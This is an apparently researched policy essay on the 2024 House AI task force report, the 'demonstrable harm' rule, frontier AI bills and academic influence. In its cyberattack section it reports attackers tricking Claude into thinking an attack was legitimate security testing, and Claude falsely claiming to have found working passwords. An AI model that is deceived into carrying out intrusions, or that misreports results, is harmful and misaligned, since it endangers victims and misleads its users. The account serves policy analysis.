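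Task force members tried to add safety research to the bills of June 2026. The House Science Committee accepted two amendments from Valerie Foushee, whose North Carolina district includes several research universities. One expanded the bill that would make CAISI permanent to include research on explaining how AI systems reach their results. The other added support for independent testing to a bill on training AI researchers. Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's authorised funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. Neither of Foushee's amendments reserves a share of the NSF's budget or of NAIRR's computing time for safety.

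## Whether waiting for demonstrated harm was the right rule

Research on AI's dangers matters more if Congress will act only on harms that someone has already shown. The task force gave roughly this advice twice. On synthetic content, it told Congress to address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms". On open models, it advised against placing undue burdens on developers without "clear, demonstrable risk". Both are forms of a demonstrable-harm rule, under which lawmakers respond to demonstrated harms and do not burden people because of speculative ones.

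The members applied the rule to only two subjects, but it fits their general preference for narrow, incremental laws, and some readers took it as their attitude to AI as a whole. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, for example, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank enthusiastic about new technology, praised the report for rejecting "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios".

The two phrases differ because a harm has already happened, while a risk is only a chance of harm, which a good experiment can demonstrate before anyone is hurt. If novices with a chatbot grew a virus in a laboratory far more often than novices without one, that would be a demonstrable risk even though nobody had fallen ill. The rule is much easier to defend if it is read loosely, as requiring Congress to wait for good tests, than if it is read strictly, as requiring Congress to wait until people have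 been hurt.

### Who loses under the rule

The rule disadvantages people who worry about catastrophic risk, since nobody can point to a past AI catastrophe. It also disadvantages some who worry about present harms. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, told Iyer and Hendrix that AI systems can develop unexpected and even arbitrary preferences, so that unfair results may go "both undetected and uncorrected". When a hiring program rejects someone for a bad reason, that person usually never learns what it was. The company has the data that would prove discrimination but little incentive to examine it.

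The rule of waiting for demonstrated harm works best for people whose injuries leave evidence that they or their lawyers can get. Robert Williams could show how face recognition had harmed him because the police had a file on his arrest, and a teenager whose classmates fake a nude picture of her can show the picture.

Some claims about present harm also deserve scepticism. Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political deepfakes from those elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. A broad law against political deepfakes would have restricted much satire and campaign advertising, and most of the damage it was meant to prevent did not occur.

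### Sorting the recommendations

The task force's 85 listed recommendations can be sorted by their main purpose. A recommendation belongs under catastrophic risk if it is mainly meant to prevent mass casualties or an irreversible loss of human control, and under present harms if it is mainly meant to prevent or remedy damage that AI is already doing. The rest, such as advice on research or on adopting AI, belong under neither. The totals are approximate because several recommendations serve more than one purpose.

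| Kind of harm | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 3 | Concentrating on demonstrable harms and physical threats; restricting the physical tools for CBRN attacks; monitoring open models |
| Present harms | 20 | Human review of important decisions; technology-neutral privacy laws; checks on medical AI after it reaches the market |
| Neither | 62 | Basic research; AI literacy; government use of AI; electricity for data centers |

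All three recommendations on catastrophic risk come from the discussion of open and closed systems, and one of them is a version of the demonstrable-harm rule. A broader count could include the advice to oversee autonomous weapons and improve the evaluation of AI systems, but the total would still be small.

Counting recommendations is a crude way to measure concern, since one strong proposal can matter more than twenty weak ones. But none of the three recommendations is strong, because none would require frontier developers to change what they were already doing.

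### Reasons to wait

People who favour waiting have good reason to distrust forecasts of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, which has no earlier cases and no accepted theory. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and barely changed their estimates. A legislator could justify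 very different laws depending on which estimate they chose.

However, unreliable forecasts can lead to too little concern as well as too much. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Bad forecasting is therefore a reason to prefer laws that would do little damage if the forecasts proved wrong, and lawmakers need not wait for demonstrated harm to pass such laws.

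Early laws can also preserve early mistakes. When the European Commission drafted its AI Act in April 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and negotiators had to add them. Had the EU passed the original text quickly, its comprehensive AI law would have barely covered ChatGPT. The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order had a similar problem. The order required reports on models that developers trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with about a thirtieth of that.

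Finally, existing regulators can deal with many harms without a new law, as the task force emphasised. This argument is sound for most uses of AI but much weaker for frontier models, because no federal agency in 2024 had a general power to inspect such a model before its release or to block the release.

### Reasons not to wait

David Collingridge, who taught at Aston University, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what damage it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for demonstrable harm lets policymakers act with knowledge of the damage, but only after change has become harder to make.

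Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, criticized the task force in her reply to Iyer and Hendrix. She thought regulating only after harm had occurred was inadequate for AI safety, and compared it to how lawmakers left social media alone for two decades. She wanted basic guardrails, transparency requirements and attention to safety early in a product's development, none of which the members had called for.

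The history of faked intimate images supports her. They were the task force's clearest example of a demonstrable harm, and both parties wanted to stop them. Deepfake pornography was spreading on Reddit by late 2017, but Congress did not make it a federal crime until May 2025. Congress took more than seven years to act on a harm that almost nobody defends, so it will probably take longer when large companies oppose a law.

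For a danger that develops slowly, such a delay is bad but tolerable. For a pandemic it would make the law useless. A simple calculation separates the cases. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *D* the damage it would do before a later law could take effect, *s* the share of that damage an early law would prevent, and *C* the cost of the early law. The early law is worth having if

*p* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

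People who want to wait doubt that anyone knows *p*, expect clumsy laws to have a low *s*, and think *C* is large because regulation slows useful technology. Their opponents think *D* could be enormous, because some harms are irreversible and Congress is slow. A possible compromise is to require companies to report accidents, which costs them little and so can be worthwhile even if *p* is small. A licensing system costs much more and needs stronger evidence.

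### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Academics had almost the same argument in 2025 under the name "evidence-based AI policy". It began in September 2024, when a group of mostly university researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Narayanan, called for AI policy to be based on scientific evidence about risks. They thought experts disagreed so much because the evidence was limited, and they wanted governments to help improve it.

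Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They too wanted good evidence, but warned that a demand for it can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer. The three also considered the evidence on AI biased, because companies decide what to disclose, many AI researchers work for those companies or take their money, and researchers find familiar and easily measured harms more readily than new ones. If lawmakers act only on this evidence, they will neglect harms that nobody has had the resources or incentive to study.

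They proposed regulating first in ways that produce evidence. They listed fifteen such measures, few of which would stop a company from building anything. The measures included registers of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Bommasani and colleagues took a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* that July. They wrote that policy should follow evidence and also help produce it faster. They proposed incentives for companies to test models before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Alondra Nelson, who had welcomed the task force's report, was a co-author.

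Li also helped lead the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for the state's governor. The group rejected the strict form of the demonstrable-harm rule, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It counted careful prediction as evidence, along with observed harm. Within ten months of the task force's report, California's legislature passed a law that made the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could therefore take precautions without imposing a ban or requiring a licence.

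By the standard of either academic group, the task force's main mistake was to require evidence without giving anyone enough power to obtain it. The members advised Congress to monitor open models and support better evaluations, and the ACLU's Cody Venzke welcomed the idea of the government being able to assess AI's harms. But monitoring is of limited use if companies are allowed to keep their test results and accidents secret. Even Chilson, who liked the rule, complained that people often judge AI systems on "vibes" instead of verifiable results. If the tests are that poor, nobody can use them to demonstrate even a real danger.

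### Cyberattacks

The members called advanced AI cyberattacks "largely speculative", which was a fair description in December 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI had reported that hackers working for several governments were using chatbots, but mainly for research, translation and help with simple code. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack before 2027, but almost certain that AI would make parts of hacking faster and more effective.

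Within months, the attacks were much less speculative. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much to demand from each, sometimes more than $500,000. In November it described an espionage campaign that it attributed to the Chinese state. The attackers had tricked Claude into believing it was doing legitimate security testing, used it to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people intervened at only a handful of decisions in each attack.

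Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so the attack fell just short of the fully automated kind that the British agency had considered unlikely. But it was an advanced attack, AI carried out most of it, and Anthropic detected it just nine months after the task force's report.

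Official tests soon showed greater ability. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It first gave access to selected companies and organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

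These events complicate both sides' arguments. The harm appeared gradually and defenders had some time to respond, as supporters of the rule expect. But the public learned about the 2025 attacks because Anthropic chose to publish them. Federal law did not require disclosure, and another company could have closed the accounts and kept quiet. A rule that waits for demonstrated harm therefore depends heavily on the honesty of the firms best placed to see it. If the attackers had used an open-weight model on their own machines, there might have been no company to notice.

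### Biological weapons

The best experiment on biology so far supports the task force. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use the internet alone and others to use the internet and AI models from mid-2025.

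The models made no significant difference. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%). This was a much better test than asking a chatbot questions, because it included the manual skill that people can't get from written instructions.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a large advantage. The trial also could not test the far more capable models of late 2026 or show how AI would affect someone who already had training.

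Other evidence is more worrying. SecureBio, a non-profit group, and its collaborators wrote a test of the practical problems that arise when a virology experiment goes wrong. In April 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This result weakens the argument that chatbots only repeat what is in textbooks. It does not prove that a model can turn a novice into a virologist, and Hong's trial suggests that models of that period could not.

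The AI companies have been more cautious than Congress. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons.

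These decisions are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues looked for proof that AI helps, while the companies looked for proof that it does not, and weak evidence can fail to provide either. Under the demonstrable-harm rule, Congress would do nothing in that situation. The companies added safeguards, even though these cost them money and annoy some customers.

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI matched a team of leading virologists on SecureBio's test. Most experts did not expect this until after 2030, but o3 had apparently done it already. They thought safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together reduce the risk to 0.4%.

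Taken literally, the percentages imply that the precautions would reduce the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points and so prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year (0.011 × the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic). The percentages are guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object, but DNA screening would still be worthwhile unless the guesses were far too high. The task force also favoured physical controls of that kind.

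### What Congress has proposed for frontier models

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models or report accidents. Members have proposed several such bills, which would intervene at different points.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Mitt Romney and four other senators | Create a federal office to review the most powerful models for CBRN and cyber dangers |
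| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley; Obernolte and Lieu in the House | Protect AI workers who report dangers or violations of law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Require developers to take part in federal testing before they release advanced models |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Require audits of leading developers; block state laws on AI development for three years |
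| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Trahan and others | Require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports |

Romney and his colleagues introduced their bill two days after the task force published its report, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. Their bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill departed completely from the demonstrable-harm rule, because both would have the government examine models that had caused no harm. The whistleblower bill that the task force's two chairs sponsored is easier to reconcile with the rule. It would not restrict any model, but it would help people inside the companies reveal what they know.

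Lieu was willing to go further. In November 2025 he told TechCrunch that he was writing a bill of more than 200 pages that would make companies test their large language models and publish the results. No agency would examine the models itself. He said he was trying to write a bill that could pass under a Republican majority, not the one he would write if Democrats were in charge.

Obernolte's June 2026 draft was 269 pages long, and he wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the draft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would each face an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

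Few people outside industry liked the draft. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of state regulation had reason to object because the draft would replace a California law already in force with federal duties that regulators had yet to put into practice. The California law required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

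Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a standalone bill that drew on the broader draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include model cards, published descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Franklin said the bill concerned only the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Ripon Advance quotes Obernolte as saying it "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

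The FRONTIER Act clearly departs from the advice Obernolte gave in 2024. It would impose the burden of an independent audit on companies whose models had never contributed to a disaster. It would also regulate the development of a tool, whereas he had said at the task force's press conference that America regulates outcomes. But the departure is modest, because most of the duties would produce information, much as both sides of the academic dispute had recommended, and they would spare the small companies that the task force had worried about.

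State laws may have influenced Obernolte's change of position as much as new evidence of danger did. He and his co-sponsors present the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Congress would struggle to replace California's frontier law without a national standard. The attacks of 2025 and the companies' own precautions would have made such a standard easier to defend, but the public record does not show whether state laws or the new evidence mattered more to him.

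Like the CREATE AI Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Romney's bill lapsed in early January 2025.

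## Whether the academics changed the text

It is just as hard to tell what shaped the members' views in 2024. Professors spoke to the task force, but the members could have heard them without using their work, or used it in a report that would have come out much the same without it.

The list of events in Appendix II proves that the members heard academics, since it names nine people with university posts. Only the footnotes, or passages that clearly follow a particular study, can prove that the members used academic work. Proving that academics changed the text would require knowing what the members would otherwise have written. A draft from before a panel would help, as would a member's public position that changed soon after one. Without such evidence, the best alternative is to look for views in the text that the members did not already hold and were unlikely to have picked up from anyone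 else.

### The notes on open models

The chapter on open and closed systems is a good place to look for academic work because it is short and academics had studied its subject closely. Its 19 notes cite 16 works, since two notes refer to other notes and two appear to cite the same letter. University researchers led four of the 16 (notes 1, 3, 11 and 14).

The academic sources include the paper on marginal risk by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and the one on weak safeguards by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. Kapoor and Qi were doctoral students at Princeton when they wrote them. Appendix II does not list Kapoor, Qi or their Princeton co-author Peter Henderson, so on this subject the drafters relied on academics whom the task force is not known to have met.

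The share of academic ideas in the chapter may be higher than a quarter, because counting works by the lead author's employer is crude. Solaiman's paper counts as a company's work because she was at Hugging Face, though it reads much like an academic paper. The Commerce Department's report counts as the government's, though its main idea came from university researchers.

Two of the four academic works are cited in the first three notes, where drafters usually explain their terms. A drafter who needs a source for what "open" means will find another if the first is unavailable. Congressional staff also sometimes write a sentence before looking for a source, and the footnote doesn't show which came first.

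The marginal risk test is better evidence of influence, because the members' finding of limited evidence for restricting open models depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues set out the test in February 2024, the Commerce Department adopted it in July, and the task force published its conclusion in December. The members could have learned the test from the department alone, but without the paper, the department might have argued differently, and so might the task force. Academics probably influenced this chapter, mainly through the Commerce Department.

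### Participants in the notes

The drafters cited the work of at least five people who had met the task force, three of whom had university posts.

| Participant | Subject of the work | Published | Where the drafters cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene Solaiman | Ways of releasing a model | February 2023 | Open-models chapter, note 2 |
| Soheil Feizi | Removing watermarks | October 2023, in a Wired article | Content authenticity chapter, note 49 |
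| Sorelle Friedler | The limits of red-teaming | October 2023 | Research chapter, note 56 |
| Helen Toner and Tim Fist | Defining frontier AI | October 2023 | Appendix VI, note 12 |

All of this work was public before the task force existed, so the staff did not need a meeting to find it. They may have invited some of these academics because they had already read their work.

Two of the citations also appear in unexpected places. Friedler was on the panel on privacy, transparency and identity, but the drafters cited her on testing, in the research chapter. Toner and Fist were on the panel about open models, but the drafters cited their essay in an appendix on the difficulty of defining AI. The essay discusses how a regulator could decide which models count as frontier models, for example by the amount of computing used to train them. Only Solaiman's citation closely matches the subject of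 her panel.

For some of the other university participants, their more unusual proposals are a better test of influence. The members did not suggest equal taxes on workers and software, for which Simon Johnson would have been an obvious source, or a duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data, which they would probably have got from Hartzog. But this test misses people who give ordinary advice. If Bradley Malin told the members that hospitals should protect medical data, they may have followed his advice, but the text would not show it because many other people could have told them the same thing.

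A recommendation can also match an expert's advice without having come from it. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute told the members in June that a privacy law should not address AI itself, and six months later they recommended technology-neutral privacy laws. That recommendation is closer to Pugh's advice than to anything Friedler is known to have wanted from the same panel. But many Republicans and technology companies had held Pugh's view for years.

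Watermarking is the subject on which a professor is most likely to have changed some members' minds. In March 2024 two members, Anna Eshoo and Neal Dunn, introduced a bill to require AI companies to attach machine-readable labels to their systems' output. In December the task force warned that people can remove watermarks and that no single technical method will work, which is close to Feizi's position. The question was also technical, and neither party had much of a position on it to defend.

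The evidence is weak even here. An April 2024 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also found no complete solution. Someone can also support labels while knowing that a determined forger will remove them.

### What the members already thought

The chairs knew more about AI than most legislators. Obernolte is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in the subject, according to The Ripon Society. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*, he earned it in 1997 and became the House Republicans' leader on AI when Congress started to take an interest. He also owns a company that makes video games, which may be why he used games as his example of a place where AI can fail harmlessly.

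Obernolte's 1997 master's degree would have made him less dependent on professors for the basics and more confident in disagreeing with them, though it predates the methods behind today's chatbots by two decades. In March 2023, almost a year before the task force existed, he told the *New York Times* how often he had to explain to colleagues that the chief dangers would not come from "evil robots with red lasers coming out of their eyes". The task force's report has no chapter on losing control of AI, as one would expect with a chairman of that opinion, whatever Tegmark told him.

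Lieu, who has a computer science degree from Stanford, was more worried. In January 2023 he published an essay in the *New York Times* titled *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*. He wanted a federal agency for AI, and a commission to work out how it should operate. That April he introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. In June he, Eshoo and the Republican Ken Buck proposed a commission of 20 people, including outside experts, to recommend how to regulate AI.

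The commission would have given academics a much stronger position, because its outside experts would have helped write the recommendations, while the task force's experts could only advise the legislators who wrote them. The task force did not recommend the agency Lieu had proposed. It preferred to regulate by sector, as Obernolte did, so the result was much closer to his earlier views than to those of Lieu, his fellow chair.

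Some members were learning from academics outside the task force. Don Beyer had been taking classes at George Mason University toward a master's degree in machine learning. He probably learned more from a semester of coursework than from an hour with a panel. Bill Foster was a particle physicist before he entered politics.

Members had also sponsored bills on several subjects that later appeared in the report.

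| Advice in the report | Earlier bill, with its task force sponsors | First introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Countering harmful deepfakes | DEEPFAKES Accountability Act (Clarke) | June 2019 |
| Examining NAIRR | CREATE AI Act (Eshoo, Obernolte, Beyer) | July 2023 |
| Restricting the physical tools for CBRN attacks | Securing Gene Synthesis Act (Eshoo) | July 2023 |
| Standards for the government's own AI | Federal AI Risk Management Act (Lieu, Beyer) | January 2024 |

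The panels cannot have given these members their interest in the subjects. At most, they could have persuaded other members or changed the details. But academics may have influenced the bills earlier. Two people at Stanford started the campaign for NAIRR in 2020, and without them the task force might have had no such programme to discuss. Any such influence began four years before the panels, so studying the panels alone would not reveal it.

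Other bills had less effect on the report. Clarke had proposed since 2019 that companies assess the impact of their automated decisions, which Friedler and colleagues also wanted. In December 2023 Beyer and Eshoo introduced a bill to make the developers of large models disclose more about them. Eshoo had complained to the White House in 2022 about the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model that people were using to make violent and sexual pictures. The task force did not recommend mandatory impact assessments or limits on open models.

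Some members therefore already agreed with the academics who wanted stronger rules. These members probably lacked Republican votes, and a better presentation from Friedler would not have won those votes. Academics were more likely to change the text on issues where the parties did not already disagree.

In April 2026 the task force's chairs introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals and would act on many of the report's recommendations, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Its subjects include AI standards, research infrastructure and crimes committed with AI.

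### Staff, agencies and industry

Staff did much of the work on the report. The acknowledgments list Dean Alderucci first among the lead staff. *Dean Alderucci*, an undated biography from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a person of the same name as director of research at Carnegie Mellon University's Center for AI and Patent Analysis. They are probably the same person, because the name is rare.

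If so, someone with a university background helped write the report, which could matter more than any panel. The biography describes a patent lawyer who uses AI to extract knowledge from legal documents and has taught graduate courses at three universities. Someone with that background can find, assess and cite a technical paper without asking a professor. But the biography also lists years in business and more than 250 patents, so it would be a stretch to say this person represented academia.

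The American Association for the Advancement of Science has also placed researchers in congressional offices as fellows since 1973, usually for a year, and they often work on the same drafts as permanent staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was also placing AI fellows in Congress, with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risk. Fellows could have brought academic ideas into the report without appearing in Appendix II. But they work for the member who hosts them, and a fellow who favoured licensing frontier models could not have added that proposal to a report that twelve Republicans had to accept.

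Staff on the standing committees, which the members consulted, also had influence. A committee lawyer could object before publication if they thought a recommendation intruded on the committee's jurisdiction. This may explain some of the report's softer verbs, such as "examine" and "explore", at least as well as doubts about the evidence do.

Executive agencies had developed many of the ideas before the task force started. NIST published its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had recommended in 2022 that people be able to appeal to a human when an automated system fails them. The task force gave similar advice on human review, and Friedler had helped write the *Blueprint*. Friedler's White House work may therefore have influenced the report more than the June 2024 panel did, though it is hard to say whether that would count as the influence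 of an academic or of an official.

Business groups can claim at least as much influence on the report as universities can. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings and recommendations "closely align" with its call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach. In March 2023, a commission set up by the Chamber had asked the government to rely on existing laws where it could and to fill the gaps. The task force's principles on novelty and sectors are much the same.

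But the Chamber's approval is no better evidence of influence than a professor's would be. Lobbyists often tell their members that lobbying works, and Republicans who distrust regulation do not need the Chamber to suggest relying on existing law. The timing is consistent with the Chamber's influence, but also with the two groups simply sharing an opinion. By the standard applied to the academics, industry's influence on the text is plausible but unproven.

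### How legislatures use experts

Political scientists have long doubted that lawmakers simply consult experts and then decide. Carol Weiss, a sociologist at Harvard, distinguished several uses of research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Officials may use a study to solve a problem or to support a position they have already taken. Research may also slowly change how people think about a subject, until they no longer remember where an idea came from. Weiss later interviewed congressional staff and found that they often used analysis to support existing positions. She thought this could be legitimate if nobody distorted the findings and all sides had access to them.

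David Whiteman studied how congressional committees used reports from the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress scientific advice until Congress closed it in 1995. He distinguished between using a study to form a position, to refine one, and to defend one. Some task force members already supported NAIRR, so research could mostly help them refine or defend that position. Few members had firm views on watermarks, so a study could have helped them form a position.

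In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Christina Boswell, a political scientist who studied immigration policy in Europe, argued that organisations also use experts to show that they are competent to decide, whether or not they follow the advice. An organisation with this motive cares much more about being seen to consult than about what the experts say.

The task force's behaviour fits this description only in part. The members advertised over one hundred experts but named only 58, which looks like consultation for show. Yet a group interested only in appearances would have held televised hearings, and Obernolte preferred closed meetings. He seems to have wanted the members to learn something. They could have been curious when they started in February and still have found the list of experts useful for appearances in December.

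There is good evidence that research can change what politicians do. In an experiment published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters than the towns of mayors who weren't told. Because the researchers had chosen the mayors at random, they could be confident that the information caused the difference.

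Nobody can run this experiment on the task force, since there was only one. The experiment also tested a policy that is easy to accept, because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money, and hardly any mayor has an ideological objection to them. The result suggests that academics would have had more success persuading the members to support better ways to test AI than a ban on face recognition or a tax on software. The report is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with the members having reached their cautious recommendations by themselves.

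Partisanship makes it harder to use footnotes as evidence of influence. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, found that congressional committee documents were nearly twice as likely to cite scientific research under Democratic control as under Republican control. The two parties also tended to cite different studies. Drafters who needed approval from both parties may have left out work that had influenced some members but would have annoyed others.

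### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful documents would be two drafts of the same chapter, one from just before the relevant panel and one from just after it. If the warning about watermarks appeared only in the later draft, that would be good evidence that it came from Feizi, but if it was already in the earlier one, the panel was not its source. Staff notes could show which points members asked about, and comments from the standing committees could show who softened the wording.

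Few outsiders are likely to see these papers soon. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. House committees send their records to the National Archives, which normally keeps them closed for 30 years, so historians might read them in the mid-2050s. That schedule applies only if the task force's papers count as committee records. Papers in a member's own office belong to the member, who may donate them to a library or throw them away.

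Written submissions would be easier to use, because researchers can compare their wording with the report's. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used plagiarism-detection software to find lobbyists' model bills in state laws. The same method would work on the statements Pugh and Huddleston put online, and on any that other participants still have. It would find copied sentences but miss ideas that a drafter had reworded.

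Public records requests might recover some of the missing material. Feizi works at a public university in Maryland and Murray at one in California, and both states let people request public records, with exceptions. Slides or emails to the task force's staff might show what the two were asked to discuss. Federal agencies that commented on drafts are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although some of their correspondence with Congress may be exempt.

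Interviewing the staff who drafted the report would be quicker. They are better sources than the experts, who tend to remember the meetings where everyone seemed to agree with them, or the politicians, who rarely admit that they got an opinion from someone else. If asked only whether the academics were influential, the staff would probably say yes to be polite. It would be better to show a drafter the finding that there is "currently limited evidence" for restricting open models, and ask who wrote it, when, and what it said before.
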